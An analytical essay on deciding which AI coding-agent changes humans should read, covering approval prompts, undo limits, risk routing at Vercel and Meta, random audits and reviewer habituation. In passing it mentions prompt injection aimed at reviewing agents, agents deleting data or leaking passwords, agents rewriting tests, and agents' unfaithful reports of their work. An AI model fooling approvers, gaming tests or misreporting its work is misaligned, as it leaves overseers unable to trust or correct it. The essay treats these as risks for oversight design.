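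Tools differ in which files they let an agent access without approval. In a comparison of six tools by Zhong, Liao and colleagues, Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the agent's built-in tools write anywhere in the project without asking, while Gemini CLI and VS Code's Copilot asked first. For files outside the project, Cursor allowed access by default, while Gemini CLI and Copilot denied it. A developer who switches tools can't assume that the new one will allow the same actions without asking.

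### Prompts about effects, and pauses at the edge of a task

An approval prompt would be more useful if it showed what a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a tool that first runs each command in a sandbox with no network access and records its effects. A model reads a short report of those effects and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. In one test, the user asked for a database update with `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part the user wanted.

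The researchers paired 102 dangerous tasks with harmless versions that used the same request and command. With the report, the model blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the harmless ones. Without the report, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks under Claude Code's auto mode and in 6.9% when Caper handled the approvals. Both runs used other companies' models as agent and approver, so the 62.7% figure doesn't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. Caper checks only one run of a command, and the researchers didn't test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

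Caper gives its report to a model, but a tool could also show one to a person. The exception for diff readers suggests that seeing a report might get people to look more closely, though the survey's researchers list this as a hypothesis to test.

Better prompts also have to come at the right moments. Respondents in that survey most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while only 34% had done so because of a risky command. They wanted the agent to stop before changing critical code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%). In the shop, a tool could let the agent edit the checkout folder freely and pause when it first opens `shared/tax.py` for editing:

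```
Task:    add discount codes
Paused:  edit to the tax rule, which checkout and invoices use
Effect:  tax on a three-item order changes from 1.02 to 1.01
```

Salerno and colleagues add that a user who refuses an action should be able to say whether they are rejecting only that action or the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that is refused permission to delete a file with one command could reasonably try another. They also warn against turning repeated approvals into a standing permission, because the user may have approved out of fatigue.

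### What each kind of undo can't reach

An action is *reversible* if someone can restore everything it affected without unacceptable effort or expense. Among the reports by Zhong, Liao and colleagues where the outcome was known, 31% of the losses were easy to recover, 29% took substantial effort and 40% were at least partly permanent. These figures probably overstate the usual damage, because people are more likely to report serious losses than ones they quickly fixed.

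The first layer is the *checkpoint*, which returns the project's files to a saved state. A tool that saves only the edits made through its own editor can miss files changed by commands. Git skips files on the project's ignore list, which often include passwords and large data files, and an agent can delete Git's history. Zhong and colleagues' file system, *YoloFS*, avoids these gaps by holding back every file change until the user accepts it, and the agent can't accept its own changes. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed the damage and undid it, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three.

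YoloFS can't take back anything that has left the machine. In a separate benchmark run by Caper's developers, slightly more tasks ended in harm with YoloFS than with no approval step (21.2% against 19.7%), because nobody can take back a password once an agent has sent it. The owner can change a leaked password, but can't get leaked customer data back from whoever received it.

Reverting a merged change doesn't undo what the new code did to the data. Suppose the shop's change had also *migrated* the database, replacing the tax stored for each item with one total per order and deleting the old column. The reverted code would try to read a column that no longer exists. Restoring last night's backup would bring the column back but lose today's orders. It is safer to split the migration, adding the new column now and deleting the old one weeks later, once nobody expects to need it.

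A *feature flag* is a switch that turns off new code while the program is running. It affects only code that checks it. If the agent put the discount box behind a flag but edited `order_tax` directly, turning discounts off would leave the new rounding in place. It also wouldn't cancel orders that customers had already placed with a discount, or unsend their confirmation emails.

In a *staged release*, the new version goes to a small share of users first, and the system returns them to the old version automatically if, say, errors or failed payments rise. This limits how many people a fault reaches, but it also makes rare faults harder to see. If the shop has 20,000 orders a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, a fault that breaks one payment in a thousand has only an 18% chance of showing up on the first day:

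```
1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18
```

The tax edit would never trigger a rollback, because every payment succeeds. A rollback also does not compensate the customers in the first 1%.

### When undoing can replace reading

A rough calculation shows how much reading a change in advance is worth:

```
value of reading = chance of a fault × chance the reader catches it
                   × cost if the fault gets out
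```

Suppose the shop's change has a 5% chance of a serious fault, and a careful reader would catch that fault 60% of the time. If the fault would cost $100,000, reading the change is worth $3,000. Reading takes 13 hours and costs perhaps $1,300, so somebody should do it. If a flag lets the shop limit the damage to $5,000, reading is worth only $150, and the shop would do better to release the change unread and monitor it. These numbers are invented and leave out what the reader learns about the code, but they illustrate the reasoning behind Lopopolo's argument that teams lose more by waiting than by correcting mistakes later.

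Like provenance records, an easy undo helps only if someone notices the fault, so it can replace reading the changes only where the team also has a way to detect faults. The undo also has to work when it is needed, which a team can test by undoing the change on a copy of the system before releasing it.

For leaked data and deleted records, the last term of the formula stays as large as ever, and that is where a prompt or a careful reading is worth the interruption. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools make reversibility clearer to the person approving. For the shop's change, if it included the migration, the approval screen might show:

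```
Edits to 38 files          revert restores them
Discount box               flag turns it off
New tax rounding           outside the flag, needs a revert
Old tax column deleted     backup only, loses orders since 02:00
Emails to customers        cannot be undone
```

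## Which changes a person should read as models become more reliable

The comparison between the value of reading the shop's change and the cost of reading it works as a general rule. Reading pays when

```
p × d × L > c
```

Here *p* is the chance that the change still contains a serious fault after the automated checks, and *d* is the chance that the reader catches it. *L* is the loss avoided by catching it before the merge, leaving out any damage the team could easily have undone. *c* is the cost of reading, mostly the reader's time. With invented numbers:

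| Change | p | d | L | p × d × L | c | Worth reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feature | 5% | 50% | $2,000 | $50 | $40 | Yes |
| Same feature, more reliable model | 1% | 50% | $2,000 | $10 | $40 | No |
| Payment code, more reliable model | 1% | 50% | $50,000 | $250 | $40 | Yes |

The break-even loss is c / (p × d). With the same reader, it rises from $1,600 when the fault rate p is 5% to $8,000 at 1% and $80,000 at 0.1%. As models improve, fewer changes are worth reading, and the ones still worth reading are those that could do the most damage.

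The rule also applies to part of a change. The shop may not want to pay someone to spend 13 hours reading all 1,900 lines, but reading the edit to `shared/tax.py` takes minutes. If that reading costs $10 and a tax error could cost $5,000, even a 1% chance of an error justifies it.

Readers are more likely to catch a fault in some changes than in others. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviews were less likely to catch the defect if the change covered more directories, if the file had more earlier commits, or if the developer had more reviews in total. When an agent's change spans many directories, it therefore takes more effort to read and the reader is less likely to find a fault in it.

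Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* suggests estimating the loss by considering what happens when the code breaks, how long it will be in use, and how many people need to understand it. The formula leaves out the number of people, so a team that values shared knowledge should add a term for it to the left-hand side.

Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but even rough estimates can separate a payment fault from a typo in the documentation, because the fault can cost thousands of times as much.

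### Sorting changes by risk

*Risk routing* applies the rule by sending some changes to a person and merging others on automated checks alone. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, Danjou (2026) would automatically merge a library update that passes the tests and a security scan, and spot-check a code clean-up whose tests pass. He would save close reading for changes that alter behaviour, touch shared interfaces or are hard to roll back. Danjou's company, Mergify, sells merge automation.

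The tax edit needs close reading, but it would get only a spot-check if the sorting relied on an agent that labelled it a clean-up.

The simplest safeguard is a list of *protected paths*, files and folders where every change needs a person's approval. Kilo's *Code Review Has Changed. The Contract Needs to Change Too* names billing, permissions, data deletion, database migrations and security among the areas that need the deepest review. Matching a file name against a list requires no judgement, so a persuasive description of the change can't get around it. The list misses dangerous code in unlisted files, and somebody has to keep it up to date.

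The messaging company Customer.io rates a change's complexity first, then its risk, and only then considers evidence such as tests, feature flags and rollback plans, according to *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. Good evidence raises confidence in a complex change but can't reclassify it as simple. This order is sensible because an agent can write fifty tests in a minute. A change that touches several areas gets the rating of the riskiest one.

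Small or familiar changes aren't always safe. Camunda's *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes* normally requires a second person to review a change, but exempts low-risk changes that a model has reviewed. These include documentation, typo fixes, and configuration changes, although one wrong configuration line can take down a whole service. Camunda still requires a second person for anything that affects production or business logic. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* has a better starting point, asking of every change, "If this is wrong in production, what user-facing behavior breaks?" The answer gives an estimate of the loss, which file types and line counts don't provide.

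### Vercel's automatic approver

The web-hosting company Vercel describes one of these systems in detail in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. The repository contains Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. A Gemini model reads each pull request's diff, title and description and labels it high or low risk. The model must quote lines from the diff before it gives a label. Each assessment costs about five cents.

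Changes to payments, authentication, security, data integrity or infrastructure count as high risk and need human review. Styling, tests, documentation, refactoring and features behind a switched-off flag count as low risk, and the tool approves them automatically. Fixed rules override the model in two cases. A pull request with 100 or more changed files is always high risk, and changes to protected paths always need human review.

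Vercel introduced the system in three phases. At first the labels had no effect, and the company spent about three weeks improving the prompt. Then engineers could see and dispute the labels. In the last phase, low-risk changes no longer needed a reviewer, although authors could still ask for one.

During the experiment, Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. If review made no difference, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. Developers also chose which of their changes to have reviewed, perhaps the ones they were less sure of, and a revert count misses faults that nobody notices. The result is still decent evidence that skipping these reviews didn't cause many obvious failures.

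Reviewers' workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes got a first review in 9 hours instead of 24.7. Reviewers raised a security concern on 27.2% of high-risk pull requests, up from 6.3%. Vercel credits the lighter workload for better reviews, but it gives the 27.2% figure for "stage 2". If that was the phase in which every change still needed approval, the visible risk labels are the more likely cause. Rubber-stamping of high-risk changes barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%. The only rollback that involved an incident came from a change that the model had flagged as high risk and a person had approved.

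Vercel sells the agent that posts these labels, so it has an interest in the experiment looking successful. The repository also suits automatic approval unusually well, because much of it is web pages.

### Meta's, with a record for each source

Meta built a much larger system, RADAR, after the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the lines per change more than doubled. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them.

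Many of these come from *runbooks*, prepared prompts for one kind of job, such as removing dead code. Each runbook must qualify for automatic approval separately. Over the previous 60 days, it must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and rejections, and produced a minimum number of merged changes. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore differ in whether they have automatic approval, if people have reverted changes from one of them.

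A change from an approved runbook still has to pass three checks. First, fixed rules exclude some code, including code covered by financial-reporting law. Second, a machine-learned score estimates the chance of a production incident. Changes from trusted runbooks can merge if this score puts them in the safest 50%, and changes from other runbooks can merge if it puts them in the safest 20%. The default for changes written by people is the safest 5%. Third, a reviewing model must classify every edit as safe with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. The change then waits for a set time so that a person can reject it. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes.

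The model doesn't review scripts that make the same mechanical edit everywhere, because people approve those scripts. This is a good use of reading time. Reading a script carefully might cost $200, which is four cents per edit if the script makes 5,000 edits.

Changes that went through RADAR had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. But RADAR selects low-risk changes, which should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them, so the figures are some evidence that the selection works. To measure the effect of skipping human review, Meta would have to randomly assign similar low-risk changes to a person or to RADAR. Adams and colleagues seem to report in a footnote that experts who examined the incidents concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, which is relevant but depends on hindsight.

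Adams and colleagues also report that safety held up when Meta raised the limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. They give revert and incident rates only for the whole set, not separately for before and after the increase, so readers can't check this. They also claim that the median time to close fell by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, but human-reviewed changes presumably took several times as long to close.

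### When the risk estimate is wrong

An automatic approver also makes mistakes. Vercel's model labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk, so it labels about one in thirteen as low risk. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the 10% of changes with the highest risk scores catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 40% have lower scores, so they aren't flagged.

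Letting a model choose which changes a person reads can save money even if it misroutes some of them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes affect security, each with the values for payment code in the table above, and the other 900 are ordinary features with a 1% fault rate. Not reading the 900 saves $27,000 after subtracting the cost of the faults that readers would have caught. If the model wrongly lets eight security changes go unread, the expected loss is $2,000. But if a fault in those eight could cost $5 million instead of $50,000, the expected loss is $200,000. A fixed rule should therefore send any change that could ruin a company to a person, whatever its estimated risk.

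The errors may also be concentrated in changes whose faults are hardest to see. Vercel tuned its model to err toward false alarms, but a change is labeled low-risk by default if the model finds no evidence of risk in the code. The shop's refund code isn't in the diff, so the model would have no line to quote as evidence. An approver that also follows the calls from `order_tax`, or compares its output before and after the change, would be more likely to catch the fault.

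Somebody might also write a change to fool the model that approves changes, for example by hiding instructions in invisible characters. Vercel removes these characters and never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. Its model can't run anything and can return only one of two labels. A change that fools the model might not be low-risk, though Vercel describes the worst case as the approval of one low-risk change.

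### More changes and rarer faults

A team that merges 100 changes with a 5% fault rate ships five faulty ones. If a better model cuts the rate to 1% and the team merges 1,000 changes, it ships ten. At $2,000 per fault, the expected loss doubles from $10,000 to $20,000.

Reading all 1,000 changes would cost $40,000 and save about $10,000, so it still isn't worth doing. Even when the rule directs reading time to where it is most useful, the total damage can be more than the team can accept. The team then needs a safeguard that is cheaper per change than a reader, such as better tests or a limit on how many changes merge in a day.

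Rare faults are also harder to catch. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this problem in automated industrial plants. Automating the easy work leaves people to do the hard parts and watch for failures. People are bad at watching when almost nothing happens, and their skills fade without use, yet they have to take over when something goes wrong.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh used a flight simulation in 1993 to test how well people monitor automation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions. They missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught the failures well, so the problem was divided attention. A programmer who reviews an agent's work between other jobs is closer to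 the participants who also had to steer and manage fuel.

Rarity alone can make people more likely to miss what they are looking for. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searching images for a target object missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. The size of the effect may be different for reading code, which is a different task from searching images.

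The closest evidence from code review is observational. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, they requested fewer changes, and their effort on inline comments fell by 22%. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written pull requests fell in the same repositories over the same period.

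This looks a lot like complacency, but reviewers may also have learned which faults an agent rarely makes or how to give it better tasks. The study didn't measure how many faults they missed. Researchers could settle the question by planting faults in 20% of the changes for one group of reviewers and 1% for another.

If the reader's chance of catching a fault fell from 50% to 20%, reading the payment change at a 1% fault rate would be worth $100 instead of $250. That is still more than the $40 it costs, but the reader would miss four out of five faults, so payment code needs other checks as well.

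A tool could measure how often readers notice faults by planting a known fault in a few of the changes it sends for review, recording whether the reader notices it, and removing it before the merge. Airport screening machines sometimes do something similar, adding a fake weapon to the image of a bag. With planted faults, readers also encounter faults more often. The removal has to be completely reliable, and reviewers should agree to the practice beforehand.

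### Longer tasks fail more often

A single reliability figure for a model can mislead, because longer tasks go wrong more often. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, at 16 hours or more, though METR's measurements become unreliable at that length. The model's 80% horizon, the length at which it fails one time in five, is only 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That is at most a fifth of the 50% horizon.

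A failure rate of one in five is still far too high for unread code. METR gives no 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. For a rough idea, one can draw METR's type of curve through the two points, taking the 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours:

| Success rate | Task length for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours |
| 95% | about 30 minutes |
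| 99% | about 4 minutes |

The last two rows extrapolate well beyond the data and could be badly wrong. Many failed test tasks also wouldn't become escaped defects, because a team's own checks would catch them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects a similarly wide gap on large coding tasks that are easy to check. It predicts that by the end of 2026, models will complete tasks of years to decades half the time, but that the task length at 90% reliability will be more like hours or days.

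Reliability also depends on the kind of task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR (2026) adds that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. A good record with short bug fixes is weak evidence about a two-day feature, so a tool should keep separate records by task type and length.

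### Random audits

To find out how often unread changes are faulty, a team can pick some of them at random and have a person read them closely. If 1% of changes are faulty and the auditor misses nothing, the chance of finding no fault in 300 audits is

```
0.99^300 ≈ 0.049
```

If 1% of changes had a serious fault, the chance of finding none in 300 random audits would be just under 5%. So a team that finds no serious fault in 300 audits can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For any number of clean audits, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of audits. If the team finds one fault, the limit is about 4.7 divided by the number of audits, or 1.6% for 300 audits.

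Auditors miss some faults, though. If they catch only half of the serious ones, 300 clean audits show only that the true rate is below about 2%. The calculation also requires a random sample, so it doesn't apply if authors choose which changes get a close reading or if the tool audits only the changes it flags as suspicious.

Audits can then determine when to stop reading a category of change in full. A cautious team would use the upper limit from its audits, not its best guess. If ordinary readers and auditors are equally good at catching faults, *n* clean audits put p × d below 3/n. Reading every change stops paying when 3/n × L is less than c:

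```
n > 3 × L / c
```

For the ordinary feature, with a loss of $2,000 and a reading cost of $40, this requires 150 clean audits. For payment code, with a loss of $50,000 and the same reading cost, it requires 3,750. Since each audit costs c, the total cost is always three times the loss from one fault, which is $6,000 for the ordinary feature and $150,000 for payment code.

A team that makes 20 payment changes a week would need over three and a half years to collect 3,750 audits, even if the model never made a mistake. Most teams can't gather that much evidence, so they will have to keep reading payment code. Audits also can't reveal a fault that no reader would spot, however many the team collects.

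A new model version makes this harder, because audits of the old model's work don't establish the new model's error rate. The new model may make fewer mistakes overall but make them where nobody expects them. Starting again from zero after every update would be wasteful, so a team could first run the new model on past tasks with known answers, then audit new changes heavily for the first few weeks. Adams and colleagues don't include a change of model in their criteria for runbooks, so a runbook might keep its 60-day record after an update that makes the record out of date.

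Once a team stops reading every change in a category, it should keep auditing a share of them. A team that audits 5% of 1,000 changes a month needs six months to complete 300 audits, and by then it may well be using another model. It could audit a larger share at first and reduce it as clean results come in.

### How users behave as they gain experience

Most users don't calculate any of this. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company analysed how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

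Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may well be right, but people don't interrupt only when they catch a mistake. The most common reason was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and the next was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users still let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. The data were collected before August, when Claude Code made automatic approval the default, so the same measurement now would partly reflect that change.

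On Anthropic's API, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. A rule based on risk would probably involve people more often in the complex tasks. Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex tasks.

Anthropic also argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It notes that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while even the longest turns in Claude Code last about 45 minutes, though it warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable. The comparison is also a poor reason to supervise less, because the model fails half of those five-hour tasks.

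Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the model is. They define five levels by the user's role:

| Role | What the user does | Example in a coding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | Accepting a suggested line |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent | Writing some files while the agent writes others |
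| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Commenting on the agent's plan |
| Approver | Gives permission only in specified risky cases | Approving an edit to a protected file |
| Observer | Monitors the agent | Watching a log of merged changes |

These roles, like Jha and colleagues' six levels, describe ways of using an agent, so a tool doesn't have to turn its users into observers when models improve. The same person can be an observer for documentation and a collaborator for payment code on the same afternoon.

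### The interface at three levels of reliability

The interface should therefore depend on the measured record for each kind of change, not on one setting for the whole tool.

| Reliability for this kind of change | Which changes a person reads | What the screen shows first | User's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: reading nearly always pays | All | The diff, in small pieces | Operator or collaborator |
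| Middling: reading pays for some changes | Protected, high-risk and randomly chosen ones | Changed behaviour, then the risky parts of the diff | Consultant or approver |
| High: reading pays only where losses are very large | Protected ones and a random sample | Open decisions, audit results and faults | Approver or observer |

When models are unreliable, the agent should work in small steps and stop for the developer to approve its plan. The shop's developer would get the discount feature as several short pull requests, with the diff open and no button to accept everything. The tool should make reading easy, because reading catches the most faults at this stage.

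When models are moderately reliable, the tool can open on "three-item order: tax was 1.02, now 1.01", with `shared/tax.py` expanded below it and routine files collapsed. It should give the reason for sending the change to a person, such as "edits a protected file" or "chosen at random". A reader who knows the tool picked a change for its risk has reason to expect a fault. Random audits need a different prompt because most will find nothing. The tool could ask the auditor to write down what the change does before showing the agent's summary.

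Once models are highly reliable, the discount box change might merge without anyone reading the code. The tax edit would still wait for the owner to say which rounding rule the shop uses. The main screen would replace its list of pull requests with the number of changes merged unread, the number of audits completed and what they found, and the faults customers reported. The full diff should always be one click away.

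Several events should return a category to closer reading:

- An audit or a customer finds a serious fault.
- The model, its instructions or its tools change.
- A task is much longer than those in the record, or touches a kind of code that has no record.
- The agent edits files outside the scope of the task, or rewrites existing tests.
- Readers miss more of the planted faults.
- The undo or the monitoring stops working.

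Reviewers approving more often and commenting less could be another warning sign, although *Habituation at the Gate* can't establish that they are missing faults. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) explores detecting habituated reviewers automatically with sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of text as numbers. If a tool detects the pattern, giving the reviewer fewer changes would probably help more than telling them to concentrate.

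Teams should set these limits before they see any results, as Vercel did, and should base each one on the normal rate for the same kind of change. Vercel would have ended its experiment if the revert rate had exceeded 5.1%, three times the repository's usual rate. But the low-risk changes that people reviewed had a revert rate of only 0.39%, so that limit would have allowed a thirteenfold increase. Vercel's 1% limit for changes that skipped review was much more useful.

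The return to closer reading should happen automatically and apply only to the affected category. Meta can pause automation for a single source after an incident while the others continue. The screen should also show what would end the closer reading:

```
Checkout pages:   read every change
Reason:           new model version
Clean audits:     12 of 150 needed
Usual setting:    1 change in 20, chosen at random
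```

Developers also need to be able to review a category of changes when it returns to them. If the shop's developers haven't read checkout code for six months, they will review it slowly and miss a lot, which is the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Sharing the audits among all the developers, instead of giving them to one specialist, would keep more people familiar with the code.

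## Whether a person must approve every change

A team that chooses its reading by risk will merge many changes that nobody has looked at. Some programmers think no team should do that, while others would drop mandatory human review for nearly everything. In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues for dropping it. His case rests on three premises:

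- Agents can serve every goal of code review at lower cost than people.
- When agents write the code and people must review it, the review gives only the appearance of assurance, and people can't keep up with the volume.
- For routine changes, mandatory human review already costs more than it is worth.

Despite his title, he would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility. For most other changes, including bug fixes, library updates and incremental features, he thinks approval by an independent agent is enough. People would see a summary of what the agents agreed on and step in when the agents were unsure or a change crossed a risk threshold. His proposal is much closer to risk routing than to StrongDM's rule against human review. But the invented shop's discount codes are an incremental feature, so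 the tax edit would go through without a person reading it unless somebody had set a threshold for tax code.

### Whether agents find as many faults

Monperrus relies on other people's studies for his claim about defects. He notes that agents went from solving under 2% of the problems in SWE-bench to over 70% by late 2025. But SWE-bench gives the agent a description of the problem to fix, while a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has described. For reviewing itself, he mainly cites work from 2022 and 2023, including a paper on CodeReviewer, a model trained on diffs and review comments that, unlike an agent, can't open other files or run the code.

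One of his questions for future research is how agents and people compare on the same set of known defects. He writes that without such a benchmark, claims in either direction "rest on proxy evidence".

Current models are far better than the ones he cites, so the age of his evidence doesn't make him wrong. Claude Opus 5 named most of the known bugs in CRBugBench. A good agent may well find more ordinary bugs than a busy colleague, but CRBugBench can't show whether it does, since half of its bugs were included because a human reviewer caught them.

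Agents' reviews are slower and less consistent than he suggests when he calls them instantaneous and deterministic. Opus 5 took about ten minutes per review, and in Song's experiment one Claude model found very different numbers of errors each time it reviewed the same texts.

His answer to missed defects is to run several agents, perhaps based on different models, and merge only if they all approve. That catches more faults but also holds up more good changes. If each of three agents wrongly objects to 10% of good changes, and their mistakes are independent, the team holds up 27% of them:

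```
1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27
```

If the agents tend to miss the same faults, as Song's did, extra reviews catch few additional ones. He would use specialised models to review security. He has no full answer to *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in a comment or other text so that the reviewing agent approves code it should block. He acknowledges that human reviewers don't have this weakness.

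### Reading everything and reading nothing

Monperrus argues that people approve agent-written code because it looks right, the tests pass, and careful review would take too much effort. But the 2015 paper he cites for this predates coding agents. The newer evidence is mixed. The reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* approved more and more agent-written changes over time. At the company studied by He and colleagues, however, pull requests with the AI label drew slightly more human comments than similar ones without it. Rubber-stamping is a problem, but the evidence doesn't show that human review of agents' code is worthless.

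The replacement he proposes could easily have the same problem. Someone who approves a summary of what the agents agreed on has less information than someone with a diff, and approving it takes even less effort. Yang and colleagues also found that agents' own reports often contain unfaithful claims.

He is right about the volume. The load per reviewer doubled at He and colleagues' company. But this only shows that people can't read everything well. Suppose a team has time to read 30 of every 100 changes properly, or to skim all 100. Five of the 100 have a serious fault, and a proper reading catches 60% of faults while a skim catches 10%:

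| What the team does | Expected faults caught |
|---|---|
| Skims all 100 | 0.5 |
| Reads 30 at random | 0.9 |
| Reads the 30 riskiest, which include three of the five faults | 1.8 |
| Reads nothing | 0 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how requiring a person to approve every change can do harm. The rule pushes the team towards skimming, which catches fewer faults than reading 30 changes chosen at random. This is a good argument for dropping the rule but continuing to read some changes.

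### What the cost comparison leaves out

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus writes that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their hours on review, and that a change often waits more than a day for a response. He also counts friction between colleagues as a drawback of review. The figure for hours comes from a 2018 study at Google, so it describes people reviewing code written by people.

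He asserts that the point where review stops being worthwhile "has already been reached", but he gives no figure for the benefit. To show that, he would need to know how many serious faults people catch after the agents have finished, and how much harm those faults would have done. Vercel's trial of skipping review for low-risk pull requests is better evidence for his conclusion than anything he cites. He is probably right about documentation and styling.

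He also recommends pair programming, design discussions and mentoring to replace what review did for the team. These may be better uses of people's time, but they also take hours, which he leaves out of the comparison.

### Explanations and understanding

Monperrus makes those recommendations because he sees a risk in losing the informal conversations through which teams share knowledge. He still thinks agents can transfer knowledge better than reviewers do. He argues that reviewers pass on knowledge only when they happen to know something relevant and have time to write it down, while an agent can explain any file or design decision when asked and update the documentation at every merge. He also lists awareness of colleagues' changes as a goal of review, but never explains how agents would provide it.

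An explanation on demand helps only someone who knows to ask for it. An agent could explain the shop's `order_tax` function, including that it now rounds once per order, but nobody would ask because nobody knows it changed. A developer who knew that refunds round each item might object as soon as a colleague mentioned the new rule. People also need some understanding of a system to notice when an agent's explanation of it is wrong.

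On the other hand, review may not teach people very much. A colleague who skimmed a diff may remember none of it a few months later, and companies have always depended on code whose authors left years ago. Willison's comparison with another team's service supports a similar point, since no programmer understands everything their work depends on. This weakens the case for requiring everyone to review changes, but the team still needs somebody who understands the code, even if an agent can explain it.

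In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) treat the loss of understanding as a safety risk at the companies that build AI. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite two experiments on what happens to people's understanding when a model does the work.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, reports an experiment in which 52 mostly junior developers completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Some were randomly chosen to have access to an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%, with the widest gap on debugging questions. The assistant also didn't make people significantly faster.

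How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who had it write or debug most of the code typically scored below 40%, while those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain code it had written, scored 65% or more. So a model's explanations may well build understanding in people who ask for them and think about them. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and curious people might have done well anyway. The study also measured what people learned about a library in one short session, so it can't show how well an experienced developer would know their own system after a year of delegating to agents.

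In the other experiment, by Kosmyna and colleagues in 2025, people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less of what they had written and felt less ownership of it. This may not hold for code, because programmers return to it and have to make it run.

### Fewer comments on longer changes

Bodkin and colleagues also measured how much attention reviewers give to code in open-source AI projects. They collected pull requests from 2,135 GitHub repositories in early 2024, before coding agents were common, and from October 2025 to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code at the end than at the start. By then, at least 17% of pull requests contained traces of an AI tool, such as a line in a commit naming Claude Code.

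The researchers looked separately at "fleet" accounts, which merge at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, usually with automation. They counted as reviewed any pull request with a formal review by a person other than the author:

| Merged pull requests | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
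| No AI detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI detected | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| Fleet accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Outside the fleet accounts, people reviewed about the same share of changes as before but wrote less than half as many comments per line. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that reviewers were paying less attention.

Much of the decline comes from longer pull requests. The monthly figures imply that the average reviewed pull request with no detected AI grew from about 370 lines to 600. Comments on each one fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1, which is a much smaller drop than in comments per line. Some of the extra lines may be in generated files, which the study counts and people rarely comment on. Automated reviewers may also have made some human comments unnecessary. Still, if people had read the extra lines as closely as before,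 one would expect comments per pull request to have risen.

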